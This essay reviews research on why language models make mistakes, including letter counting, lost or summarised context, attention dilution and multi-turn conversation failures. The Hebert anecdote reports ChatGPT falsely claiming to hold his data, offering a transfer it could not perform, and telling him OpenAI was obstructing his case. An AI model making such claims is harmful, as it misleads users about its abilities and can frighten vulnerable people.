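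Katzir's claim about time was more plausible for the chatbots of 2023. Telling one of them to think harder gave it little extra computation unless it also wrote out its working. Many later models reason at length before they answer, so the claim is not generally true of them. Millière and Rathkopf cite Muennighoff and colleagues, who found that a model did better on difficult mathematics and science questions when it could generate more "thinking" tokens. Such a comparison has to use the same model throughout, because a reasoning model may outperform an older chatbot simply by having more knowledge.

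But extra time doesn't prevent every failure. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4 had to decode a simple cipher. It succeeded 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. Reasoning models do much better, but their accuracy still depends on how probable the answer is as text. People have a milder version of this weakness, such as when they miss a typo in a predictable sentence. A gap as large as GPT-4's suggests that the model was partly guessing plausible messages rather than applying the cipher. Katzir's diagnosis becomes more likely when a model has ample room to reason and still fails.

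### Interference, and why counting letters is hard

A model can also contain a sound method for a task while something else in it favours a different answer. The clearest example comes from small networks trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. Nanda and colleagues found that such a network first memorised answers and then developed a general method. For a while it had both, and the memorised answers continued to worsen its results on new sums until further training removed them. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes competition between circuits like these as one of the closest matches in a language model to Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. A badly designed test, by contrast, can make a model look worse than it is even when nothing inside the model interferes.

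Interference may also be part of why models miscount letters, though the usual explanation is that they read tokens rather than letters. Whether a question is simple depends partly on the form in which the information arrives. A fluent English speaker who has never learned to read would also find it hard to say how many e's there are in "seventeen".

Reading tokens doesn't make the task impossible, however. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that the number of times a letter occurs in a word is the sum of the times it occurs in each of the word's tokens. If "strawberry" arrives as "st", "raw" and "berry", the number of r's is

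0 + 1 + 2 = 3

A model could therefore learn how many r's each token contains and use this to count the r's in a word without seeing its individual letters. It would have to recall the number for each token and add them up, whereas a reader can just look at the word.

*CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested how much the division into tokens matters by asking seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, about the letters in strings of 4 to 10 characters. The models counted a given letter correctly 77% of the time on average, and GPT-4o did so 89% of the time. Whether a count was correct had almost no correlation with the number of tokens in the string (−0.05 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1). It correlated more strongly with the length of the string (−0.21) and with how often the letter occurred in it (−0.31). Tokens mattered more when the models had to say where a letter was. The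 models did worse at this when the letter was inside a longer token.

The first of these figures comes from comparing words that tokenisation splits into fewer or more pieces. Because all seven models read tokens, the study couldn't show how well they would count if they read individual letters. But it is evidence against the popular idea that a word's letters are hard to count because the word is split into many pieces.

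Other studies have looked for the count inside the model. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tested small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on 10,000 letter-counting questions. The right answer was always 1, 2 or 3, so guessing would succeed about a third of the time, and the models did little better. The Gemma and Qwen models nearly always answered "1". From these answers alone, they would appear not to be counting at all.

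But Datta and colleagues trained a simple classifier that could extract information about the letters from activity in the models' early and middle layers, well before the output. By swapping pieces of the models' internal activity between runs, they also identified parts of the last layers that lowered the probability of the correct answer. They conclude that the models often compute the right count and then suppress it.

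*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) also finds that a model's answers can differ from what its internal activity represents, in a different counting task, and traces the errors to how the model routes information. Both studies' results fit a failure to use information better than a complete lack of it. But the models in Datta and colleagues' study were small, with at most about nine billion weights, and had to give the number immediately, so the result may not apply to a large model that spells out the word first. Van Duijn and colleagues also warn that a classifier can find information that the model doesn't use.

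### When another explanation is just as good

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine how much a failure like this should count against a model. They imagine a tutor whose student does well on the tutor's own arithmetic tests but no better than chance on tests by other teachers. The tutor reasonably begins to wonder whether the student cheated or memorised the answers. Critics of language models reason in the same way:

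1. If a model has some capacity, it should do well on every kind of task for which that capacity is enough.
2. The model fails at one of these tasks.
3. So we should be less confident that it has the capacity, because the capacity is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

Concluding from a mistake that a model lacks a capacity is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best account for what was observed. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that this can be good reasoning, but they argue that a failure shows a capacity is missing only if no equally good explanation is compatible with the model having it. The alternative must be equally good because some other explanation is almost always possible.

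Their own example is counting the r's in "strawberry". They compare the failure to a limit of perception, since the model has no direct access to the letters, and so they think it is weak evidence about the model's ability to reason. The comparison is only partly right. Poor eyesight keeps information out, but some of the models that Datta and colleagues studied apparently had the information and didn't use it. That is a fault in how the model handles what it has taken in, though it isn't the same as being unable to count.

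People make mistakes that look similar. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, and Grzankowski and colleagues note that early or smaller models often gave the same answer. They also discuss an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon who is to operate on his son says "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Language models have given this answer even when the riddle was changed so that the mother died. In both cases, a familiar question seems to trigger a familiar answer before the person or model has checked the details.

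The resemblance shows that someone who understands a topic can make this kind of mistake, but not that the model understands it. We excuse people who fall for the Moses illusion because they answer correctly when asked a follow-up question, such as who built the ark. If a model also answers such a question correctly, we should excuse its mistake too.

Some comparisons also hold models to a standard that people don't meet. Lakretz and colleagues found that people matched subjects and verbs across nested clauses better than language models did. According to Millière and Rathkopf, Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than those the people had seen.

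The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this bias "anthropofabulation", scoring other minds against an inflated picture of human competence. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that critics examine the machine's score closely but pay very little attention to how researchers chose and scored the humans. Millière adds that people may expect near-perfect grammar from a model before they grant it competence, while disregarding a human's slips.

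This objection to premise 2 is fair if "anyone who understood" means an ideal person who never slips. It is weaker when the model's mistakes are unlike any that people make. Grzankowski and colleagues concede that a catastrophic enough pattern of errors could be strong evidence that a capacity is missing. They think the difficult cases are models that match or beat people on some tasks and make strange mistakes on others. Judging these cases depends on how much of the human pattern of performance is part of the capacity itself, for example whether knowing how to spell a word includes being able to count its letters.

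### What makes an excuse legitimate

This line of defence can excuse any failure. A fortune-teller who blames every bad reading on a sceptic in the audience never has to admit to having no powers. A defender of language models could likewise blame every wrong answer on the tokens, the wording of the question or some unseen process in the network. If competence is what a system can do under ideal conditions, and nobody says in advance what those conditions are, no wrong answer could show that the system lacks competence.

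An excuse is legitimate if it names a specific cause, there is evidence that this cause affected the case in question, and removing the cause restores performance. The excuse for the babies who dropped their toys meets all three conditions. Blaming Nim's vocal tract doesn't meet the third, because signing didn't restore performance.

Naming the cause of a failure means making a claim that could turn out to be false. "The model got confused" only describes the failure again. A dispute about analogies gives a better example. Webb and colleagues found that models could solve puzzles about patterns in strings of letters as well as the average person. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the order of the alphabet, and the models did worse. They concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. According to Millière and Rathkopf, Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version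 also requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which models do badly. This explanation can be tested by removing the counting from the puzzle and keeping the analogy.

A plausible cause can fail such a test. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) examines models that miscount the items in a list. Every model was more accurate on lists of random strings, by 7 to 24 percentage points, even though each item took about four times as many tokens. This is evidence against blaming the errors on the number of tokens, but it doesn't rule out every explanation based on the input, since random strings are also easier to tell apart. One model also showed an error pattern that tokens don't readily explain. When its list contained an odd number of multi-word items, its answers tended to be even numbers, and for lists of 11 items it answered "12" 85% of the time.

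Sometimes a system still fails after the obstacle to its performance is removed. Firestone describes a study in which Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks on a set of visual puzzles. The networks easily learned to tell whether one object enclosed another, but they were at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same or different, which people find trivial. The researchers ruled out poor resolution as the cause, and the networks had the same two answers to choose from as people did. Firestone takes this to be a deep difference between the networks and people rather than a superficial one.

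A right answer to the original question doesn't count as recovery on its own, because the model may have been trained on that question. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on the question of how many r's are in "strawberry". It also reports tests from November 2025 in which the leading models answered that question correctly when asked directly, but could still get slight variations wrong. For example, Gemini miscounted when the word had an extra r and the question included a distracting parenthesis.

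Help that removes an obstacle also mustn't supply the missing competence. A pen and paper help a student use what they know about multiplication, while a calculator does the multiplying for them. Similarly, a model that spells out a word and counts the letters does the task itself, but if it runs code, the code does the counting. The model still deserves credit for choosing the right code, and the model and code together can count. Examples in a prompt are harder to classify. They may clarify what the question means or teach the model the rule, and Hu and Levy note that they give the model an opportunity to learn.

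By these standards, tokenization is a weak explanation for why the voice model still counted three e's in "seventeen" after spelling the word aloud. By then, though, its earlier answer was another possible cause of the mistake.

A user can't look inside a commercial chatbot to see whether something interfered with its use of what it knows, but can ask it to write out the word, let it reason for longer or rephrase the question. If the answer is wrong each time, missing knowledge becomes a better explanation. Without these checks, the model may have had the knowledge and failed to use it, though the mistake is still some evidence that it lacked the knowledge.

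A model with a legitimate excuse for a mistake may still have only a limited kind of understanding. On the ability account, understanding a topic requires answering reliably, even with the obstacles that are part of everyday use. A student who can do long division only in a silent room, with unlimited time and a carefully worded question, knows something about division. But a teacher who needed someone to divide the bill in a noisy restaurant would have good reason not to rely on that student.

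## Checking whether the model still had the fact in front of it

Some mistakes happen because the model didn't have the fact when it answered, rather than because it failed to use it. Either the fact never reached the model, or it had dropped out of the conversation by the time the question came. If a user gave a budget of £4,000 in the first message and the software no longer includes that message in the transcript, the model doesn't have the budget to work from.

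Something like this may have happened to Paul Hebert, a web developer who began using ChatGPT in March 2025 to organise files for a legal case. Fort Worth Weekly's *Something Like Human* (2026) tells his story, and Brinsa's *ChatGPT Lost the Data and Kept the User* retells the following exchange. After three hours of work, ChatGPT gave Hebert a chart with three rows. He asked where the rest of the data was, and ChatGPT answered "I have it all" and offered to move it to a new conversation, which it couldn't do. When he asked again, it replied that it didn't know what he was talking about.

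Hebert had described the problem a little differently in a podcast interview, A Beginner's Guide to AI's *A Disturbing AI Story Big Tech Never Wants You to Hear* (2026). In that version, he worked for six to eight hours and eventually got a reply from the model that it had already given him everything it had. He also said the problem occurred three or four days in a row, so the two versions may describe different days. OpenAI didn't respond to the newspaper's requests for comment, and the cause is unclear.

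Hebert was baffled because he could scroll up and see all his material. "How can you not see this?" he remembers thinking. But the chat window and the model's context are separate. The website stores the messages to display them, and before each reply the software selects how much of that record to send to the model, so a message can stay on the screen long after the model has stopped receiving it.

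### How text drops out of a conversation

Truncation is the simplest way to lose text. When a conversation outgrows the context window, the software removes the oldest turns until the rest fits. Suppose the window holds 8,000 tokens and each exchange takes 500. Sixteen exchanges fit, and the seventeenth pushes out the first, which is often the one where the user explained the task. Unless the software leaves a note, nothing in the remaining text shows that anything is missing.

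Windows are now much larger than that. *The Position Curse* (2026) lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for GPT-5.5, which would hold 2,100 such exchanges. Truncation is therefore unlikely to explain a mistake after an hour of typed chat with a recent model, unless the user has added long documents or the product allows less than the model's maximum.

Developers call the summarising of old turns compaction, and it can begin before the window is full. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives the rule for when it starts. If H is the conversation so far and L is the model's limit in tokens, compaction starts when

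length of H ≥ α × L

where α is a fraction that the developer chooses. With a limit of 1,000,000 tokens and α = 0.8, it would start at 800,000. The summary then takes the place of H.

Summaries tend to lose the details that users later think of as simple facts. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that exact numbers and exceptions to rules are among the first to be lost. A summary might record that a drug works against several related enzymes but omit the measurements of how strongly it acts on each.

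*LANTERN* (2026) measured the loss in 94 conversations containing 1,894 facts. Halfway through each conversation, a model-written summary replaced everything except the last four messages. Only 63.1% of the facts could still be found in the result. The best method tested, which retrieved material from an archive of the conversation, recovered 78.3%. Every method had to fit its results into 6,000 characters, so a product with room for longer summaries might lose fewer facts.

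Repeated summarising loses more information. In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026), each round of summarising shortened the text to a sixth of its length, with a new conversation between rounds. After three rounds, recall of facts about particular events had fallen to 31.5%. That is still far better than the roughly 0.5% that would remain if each round kept a random sixth of the text. The user's explicit instructions about how the model should work tended to survive, so a chatbot might keep to a user's preferred style but forget what the user did on Tuesday.

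A summary is more likely to omit something than to reverse it. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 269 requirements that were still in force when coding conversations were summarised, and a model acting as judge found that the summaries contradicted only three. A bad summary is a less likely cause when a chatbot states the opposite of what the user told it, although the summary may have omitted the fact and the model may have guessed wrong.

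A model can sometimes retrieve text that is no longer in its context. *You don't need long context* (2026) gives the example of a long series of coin tosses. Any summary of fixed size will eventually lose some results, but the system can still answer questions about them if it keeps the full record and gives the model a tool for searching it.

The text may also never have reached the model. *Hallucinate This! Authors Mark Marino and Chatty G (ChatGPT) talk* (Marino and Wittig, 2026) describes how Marino opened a new thread with ChatGPT to discuss a book. He uploaded the book and gave the chatbot some cues because it couldn't see their earlier transcripts. Hebert at one point divided his project among four chats, with one to analyse the files and another to fill in the spreadsheet. Unless the results were carried over, the second chat would have had nothing to enter. A model may also receive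 only part of a text. The research system in *Every Edge Needs a Quote* (2026) cuts web pages to 20,000 characters before its model reads them.

### When the text is there but the model misses it

A fact can remain in the context and still have too little effect on the answer. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on questions about documents, with 32,000 tokens of text and then with 128,000. The median fall in accuracy was 10.4 percentage points, though one model showed no decline. With the longer text, most models also made up answers more often when asked about things that weren't in the documents. For GLM 4.5 Air, that rate rose from 3% to 12%.

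Some newer models seem to handle long text better. *GraphNIAH* (2026) tested reasoning about networks of linked items at 200,000, 500,000 and 922,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38% and 44%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60%. Neither change was statistically significant, but the 11-point fall could be real and the test too small to confirm it. The shortest text had 200,000 tokens, so the test can't show whether performance had already dropped by that length.

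The content of the extra text may matter more than its length. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a sentence giving the secret code of "the river" in a longer text and asked small open models for the code. When the rest of the text was neutral, such as random numbers or one repeated sentence, a model with 1.5 billion weights was right at least 96% of the time, even at 32,000 tokens. When the rest consisted of similar sentences about codes, its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

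Sentences that gave the river a different code caused nearly all of the drop in performance. In texts of 2,048 tokens, one such sentence cut the probability of the right code to about a quarter of its value without any filler, and six or more cut it to about 3%. Part of this drop was unavoidable because nothing marked one code as the right one. With one such sentence in the text, even a perfect reader would have had to guess between two codes. The longest texts contained about fifty such sentences on average, so low accuracy on those texts is weak evidence of how well the model read.

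Liu's explanation involves attention, the mechanism by which a model gives more weight to some earlier tokens than to others when it computes the next one. The weights add up to 1, so the fact's share is

share = e^(score of the fact) / [e^(score of the fact) + sum of e^(score) for everything else]

Suppose the fact contributes 100 to the denominator and each of 1,000 irrelevant tokens contributes 0.01. The fact's share is then 100/110, or 91%. Adding one rival that also contributes 100 reduces the share to 100/210, or 48%. Across 126,473 trials, the measured share predicted the models' losses much better than the length of the text did. But this is a correlation, because Liu didn't change the attention to see whether the answers changed too. The models also had at most 3 billion weights.

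Larger models can also do poorly with near-matches. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) gave models long lists of words containing decoys that were almost in sorted order. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4 scored 5% or less on every version of the task except a trivial one. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 30% to 35% when the decoys were close together. Spreading the decoys through the list made the task harder.

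In a conversation, competing versions of a fact appear whenever someone changes a plan or the model misstates something. If a user moves a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday and then to Friday, all three days may remain in the context. A person would choose Friday because it came last. Liu cites earlier research in which models had to give the latest value of something that kept changing, and their accuracy fell towards zero as the updates accumulated. This is a fairer test than the river codes because the order of the updates determines the right answer.

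Researchers once paid more attention to where information appeared in the input. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) found that models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 1.3, now long out of date, used information best when it came at the beginning or end. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) puts the loss for information in the middle at more than 30%. The pattern doesn't appear in every task. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested whether models could find one hidden sentence at 11 different positions and found no notable difference. But when models had to copy a long run of one repeated word with a single odd word in it, they were best at placing the odd word correctly when it came near the start.

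One of Chroma's experiments closely resembles a long chat. Chroma asked models 306 questions about chat histories averaging 113,000 tokens, then asked the same questions with only the relevant passages, about 300 tokens. Every model family did better with the short version. Since the models could usually answer once they had the right passages, many of their failures on the full histories must have come from not finding or not using those passages. Chroma sells database software for finding the relevant text to give a model, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs cause trouble. The 18 models it tested are also old now.

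But length doesn't explain every failure in a long chat. *FronTalk* (2026) tested models on web-design conversations that could exceed 100,000 tokens. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the length fairly well but still had trouble with forgetting. Claude Sonnet 4 improved when the researchers shortened its context, but still did worse than when it received the task in a single turn. Experiments with sharded conversations, which reveal a task one piece at a time, examine that remaining gap more directly.

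### Quoting, restating and asking again

A user can't inspect the text that the software sends, but can test for a lost fact in three steps:

1. Ask the model to quote the earlier statement word for word, and look for the quotation in the visible conversation.
2. State the fact again in a new message.
3. Ask the original question again.

The request for a quotation shouldn't include the answer. The user can ask, "Quote what I said about the budget." Asking "I said £4,000, didn't I?" would spoil the test by putting the figure back into the transcript. An accurate quotation also puts the fact back, near the end of the transcript, so the user can then skip the second step.

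| Quotation | Answer once the fact is back in view | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong | Right | The text was lost, or the model couldn't find it |
| Accurate | Right | The model could reach the text but had overlooked it or used it badly |
| Missing or wrong | Wrong | The text may have been lost, but something else is wrong too |
| Accurate | Wrong | Lost text isn't the cause |

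If the model corrects its answer, the original mistake is weak evidence that it doesn't understand the topic. A mistake is stronger evidence if the model has just quoted the budget as £4,000 and still recommends spending £6,000. Even then, its earlier answers may be biasing it towards the wrong figure.

A model that can't quote a statement may still have the fact it contained. *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026) used 1,985 questions to compare a memory made of summaries with one that retrieved passages from the transcript. The summaries scored 9.6 points higher when the expected answer contained only one or two words of the original wording, but 3.1 points lower when it contained more than eight. The summaries had kept the content better than the phrasing. Before concluding that a model has lost a statement it can't quote, it is worth asking the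 model what the statement was about.

Models also misquote text that they do have. In *Every Edge Needs a Quote*, a model that extracted facts from web pages sometimes joined separate pieces of text into one quotation. It did this in 6 of every 100 quotations when it reported one fact at a time and in 15 of every 100 when it reported four to seven. The system therefore checks each quotation against the page by ordinary text matching rather than asking a model. A user can do much the same by asking for one statement at a time and searching for the quoted text in the browser.

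Asking the model whether it still has access to the earlier message is unreliable, because its answer is generated text like any other reply and it doesn't necessarily have a record of what the software removed. In Chroma's test, Claude Sonnet 4 had to work out how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings. It replied that the chat history didn't give the dates, although it did. ChatGPT apparently made the opposite mistake when it told Hebert that it had all his data. A matching quotation is better evidence, because an unusual sentence is hard to reproduce without access to it.

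A model's explanation of why it lost something deserves even less trust. When Hebert asked, ChatGPT told him that OpenAI was deliberately obstructing his case because it was against Amazon, OpenAI's partner. He now calls this "complete BS", but says later replies convinced him that he was in danger. A better test would have been to ask for one particular entry from his documents. If ChatGPT couldn't produce it, he could have pasted the documents in again in small batches. He says he repeatedly tried exporting the spreadsheet again, but that couldn't bring back text the model no longer had.

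### Facts from the user and facts from training

Truncating or summarising a conversation can remove facts that the user supplied, but not general knowledge, which is in the model's weights. If a user mentions a daughter's peanut allergy and the model later suggests satay sauce, the message about the allergy may no longer be in its context. Missing text would not explain a claim by the model that satay sauce contains no peanuts.

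A correction counts as something the user supplied, even when it concerns general knowledge. Suppose a model gives the wrong formula for blending two colours, the user corrects it, and it uses the right formula for the next hour. If the software then drops the correction from the text the model receives, the model may return to the wrong formula. Restating the correction can show whether losing it caused the model to repeat the error, but the loss doesn't explain why the model made the error in the first place.

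Cutting text from the context can't erase a model's general knowledge, but the amount of text there can affect how well the model uses it. Du and colleagues hid extra text from models' attention but kept the other words in the same positions. Accuracy still fell by at least 7.9% at 30,000 tokens, and they concluded that length alone does harm. Liu found a similar effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, but disputes the conclusion. In the river-code test, hiding neutral text lowered one model's score by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving the same text visible didn't lower it at all. Liu suspects that the long gaps in position cause the harm, because models don't encounter such gaps in training.

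In Liu's own test, adding ordinary text only slightly lowered a small model's score on the general knowledge exam. The model scored 59.1% without any filler and 57.5% with neutral text that brought the input to about 4,000 tokens. Blank space of the same length reduced its score to 36.0%. A long conversation full of normal sentences is therefore a weak explanation for an elementary error about the world, at least at about this length.

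Hebert, who later took more than 300 courses on AI, describes chatbots as "statistical sentence completers" in AI Recovery Collective's *Tech Veteran Launches First Survivor-Led Organization for AI Chatbot Psychological Harm* (2025). The missing rows offer little support for that view, because a human assistant given only three documents' worth of data would also have produced a short chart. Lost text could explain why ChatGPT didn't have the data, but not why it offered to move everything to a new conversation when it had no means of doing so.

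## Checking whether earlier answers led the model astray

A model can have every fact it needs in the transcript and still make a mistake because of its own earlier replies. Those replies stay in the transcript too, so an early error can affect every later answer. A mistake that arises this way is weaker evidence that the model lacks understanding than the same mistake in a first reply.

The best-known test of this compared giving a model all its instructions at once with giving it the same instructions gradually. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete tasks into pieces and revealed them one turn at a time, which they call a sharded conversation. The revised version (2026) won a Best Paper Award at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, according to Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation*.

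### A problem in five pieces

One of their examples comes from a collection of school maths problems. Jay is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. He can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to have 60. Two every 15 minutes is 8 an hour, so

net rate = 20 − 8 = 12 snowballs per hour

time = 60 ÷ 12 = 5 hours

In the sharded version, the model learns the following, one piece per turn:

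1. The user wants to know how long Jay needs to get ready.
2. Jay is preparing for a snowball fight with his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

After the fourth piece, the obvious answer is 60 ÷ 20 = 3 hours, but to reach it the model has to assume that nothing else affects the number of snowballs. The fifth piece shows that this assumption was wrong. The new sum is easy for a model that hasn't answered yet, but one that has must continue a transcript in which the assistant worked out that Jay needs 3 hours.

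The model might repeat its answer of 3 hours and treat the melting as a side remark, perhaps adding that Jay should work quickly. It might also adjust the old answer. In 3 hours 24 snowballs melt, which leaves Jay with 36, so he needs 24 more. At 20 an hour these take another 1.2 hours, for a total of 4.2. This is still wrong because snowballs keep melting during the extra time. At the net rate of 12 an hour, the last 24 take 2 hours, for a total of 5. A model could make either mistake even if it would have easily worked out the net rate after seeing the whole problem first.

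### Five ways to give the same instructions

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models, ranging from small open ones to Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. They used about 600 sets of instructions for six kinds of task: writing Python functions, writing database queries, choosing commands for other software, solving maths problems, captioning tables and summarising sets of documents. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It had all the pieces of each set of instructions and gave at most one per turn, worded to fit the conversation. They ran every combination ten times, producing more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

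The researchers delivered the instructions in five ways. They tried the last two only on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and only for four of the tasks, so the table gives GPT-4o's average scores on those four tasks.

| Condition | What the model receives | What it isolates | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | The original instructions in one message | The baseline | 93.0 |
| Concatenated | All the pieces as a list in one message | The effect of rewording the instructions | 90.9 |
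| Sharded | One piece per turn | The effect of spreading the pieces over a conversation | 59.1 |
| Recap | A sharded conversation, then a message restating every piece | Whether a complete restatement repairs the damage | 76.6 |
| Snowball | A new piece each turn, with all the earlier ones repeated | Whether constant reminders prevent the damage | 65.3 |

The snowball condition gets its name from the way the messages grow, and it has nothing to do with Jay.

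Rewording the instructions did little harm, since scores in the concatenated condition averaged 95.1% of those in the full condition across all 15 models. Truncation is also an unlikely cause. According to the conference version, every task fitted within 20,000 tokens and most within 8,000, well short of the lengths at which text might be cut off.

The recap result is more revealing, because Laban and colleagues used the final message to give the model everything in the concatenated list and to tell it that its earlier solutions were wrong. GPT-4o had failed about 41 of every 100 sharded conversations, and the recap fixed only 17 or 18 of those. GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than when it was given the list alone, even though it had more than one attempt. The main difference between the two tests was the earlier conversation. GPT-4o-mini did much the same, rising from 50.4 to 66.5 with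 a recap, compared with 84.4 on the list alone.

A seventh task shows that many turns aren't harmful in themselves. The researchers gave both models a ten-sentence German document to translate, two sentences at a time, and neither did worse than when it received the whole document at once. Each new pair of sentences added to the translation without changing what came before, whereas the melting of Jay's snowballs invalidates the earlier answer.

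The timing of the first answer also fits this explanation. On the maths and coding tasks, the average score was 30.9 when a model first offered a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. This is only a correlation, and models may answer sooner on some kinds of problem than on others. However, working programs from sharded conversations were also 27% longer than those written from full instructions, which suggests that models kept building on old answers.

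### How large the fall was, and what kind

Laban and colleagues say in their introduction that average performance fell from 90% to 65%, a drop of 25 percentage points, or 28% of the starting value. Plain averages of the scores in their main results are lower, at about 67 for full instructions and 40 for sharded ones, so the 90% fits only the stronger results.

The abstract's figure of 39% is an average of relative losses. For each model and each task,

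relative loss = (full score − sharded score) ÷ full score

On maths, for example, GPT-4.1 fell from 91.7 to 70.7, a relative loss of 23%. On database queries it fell from 93.0 to 46.0, a loss of 51%. Averaging such losses over the tasks and then over the models gives 39%. The 2025 version also gives a figure of 35%, in the caption of its opening illustration, with no supporting calculation. The conference version has 39% there, so 39% is the better figure to use.

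An average can fall because a model has become unable to do a task or because it now does the task only some of the time. To separate these, Laban and colleagues defined two measures over the ten runs of each task:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Suppose a model solves a problem in all ten runs when it gets the full instructions, but in only six when it gets them in pieces. Its aptitude hasn't changed, because its best runs still score 100. But its worst runs now score 0, so its unreliability has gone from 0 to 100.

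The results looked much more like a loss of reliability than a loss of ability. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. In sharded conversations, a model's best and worst runs of the same task were typically about 50 points apart. Reducing the randomness in the models' choice of tokens didn't solve the problem. At the minimum setting, GPT-4o's unreliability was only 2.8 points on full instructions but still about 30 in sharded conversations. Laban and colleagues explain that a difference of one token in an early turn can change the direction of the rest of the conversation.

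The small fall in aptitude suggests that the models could still do most of the tasks, though the measure is generous: on a pass-or-fail task, a model needs only about two successes in ten runs to get full marks. But a model is unlikely to write a working database query twice by luck, so its best runs are good evidence that it could do the task. The spread between runs shows that a single conversation can be a poor measure of that ability.

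### Newer models

Most of those 15 models are now old. In 2026 Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, and The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the average loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on the Python tasks. The two averages may not be strictly comparable, because the 39% was measured against the original instructions, while The Decoder describes a comparison with the concatenated list.

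*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, July 2026) separates three ways a request can change. The user can add a detail, revise one, or move to a related task. For example, someone looking for a restaurant might mention being vegan, then change the location from New York to Brooklyn, then ask to book a table. The researchers built conversations with these changes and ended each one with a request from an existing test, so the final answer can be marked automatically.

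GPT-5.5's scores on school maths problems were as follows, with each kind of change occurring twice:

| Conversation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Whole problem in one message | 99.0% |
| User adds details | 96.0% |
| User revises details | 97.0% |
| User switches task | 87.5% |
| All three kinds of change | 80.5% |

Jay's last piece of information is an added detail, so GPT-5.5 would probably have answered 5 hours. Its large drops in score came when the task changed and it had to set aside some of the conversation and keep the rest. But on questions that required searching through documents, added details alone lowered its score from 65% to 46%.

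These maths results look much better than the 33% average loss in Laban's retest, but the two tests differ. The retest averaged over six kinds of task, and the original study divided each set of instructions into as many pieces as possible. In Tack and colleagues' conversations, the user added details only twice. Neither test included GPT-6, which could do better still.

In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) tested chatbots that search for information before they answer. They turned 750 questions that each require several facts into gradual conversations. They ran 1.5 million of these conversations with ten models and seven methods of finding documents, the largest test of this kind in September 2026. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how much its words overlapped with the correct answer. When the search used everything the user had said so far, scores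 fell by 11.7% on average.

Part of that loss came from the search, because rewording a question as a series of clues changed which documents some search methods found. But when Handa and Azad compared conversations in which the search had found every necessary document, the gradual conversations still scored 11.6 points lower, because the models failed to put the evidence together. As in the original study, unreliability rose much more (47%) than aptitude fell (1.9 points). The effect also varied a good deal between models. GPT-5.6 Luna, the highest scorer, lost 5.4 points on average, while the weaker Gemma-4-31B lost 0.7.

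### Taking the model's replies away

None of these comparisons proves that the earlier replies caused the trouble, since a gradual conversation differs from a single message in other ways. For example, a model may misinterpret an incomplete request. A more direct test is to keep the user's messages and remove the model's replies.

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) replaced each of the model's earlier replies in the sharded maths problems with a short placeholder, and accuracy partly recovered. In some of the conversations that recovered, they could identify the original error. One model had invented a detail in an early turn and relied on it to the end. Another had carried faulty reasoning through several turns and concluded that the problem was impossible.

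Huang and colleagues use the term "context pollution" for errors, inventions or habits of style that spread through a conversation because the model relies too heavily on its own earlier replies. In one real chat, a user asked for code that used a method called UMAP to group data, and later asked for t-SNE instead. The model wrote the new code but kept a setting that belonged to UMAP, which caused a bug. When they removed the earlier reply, the model wrote correct code.

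To check whether any long text would have the same effect, the researchers took 96 replies by GPT-5.2 that showed context pollution and replaced all the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. None of the 96 new replies showed it. This is evidence against length as the cause, but the zero is less impressive than it sounds, because replacing the earlier replies also removed any error the model could carry over.

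*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (November 2026) gives stronger evidence because its tests hold the rest of the conversation fixed. GPT-5-mini answered only the last message of a recorded conversation, with or without the assistant's earlier replies. Removing those replies raised its accuracy from 60% to 85% on maths and from 16% to 74% on code. The researchers had chosen problems that the model often failed, so some improvement was likely by chance alone. But a related model, GPT-5.4-mini, also improved from 56% to 69% on a full set of 107 database problems.

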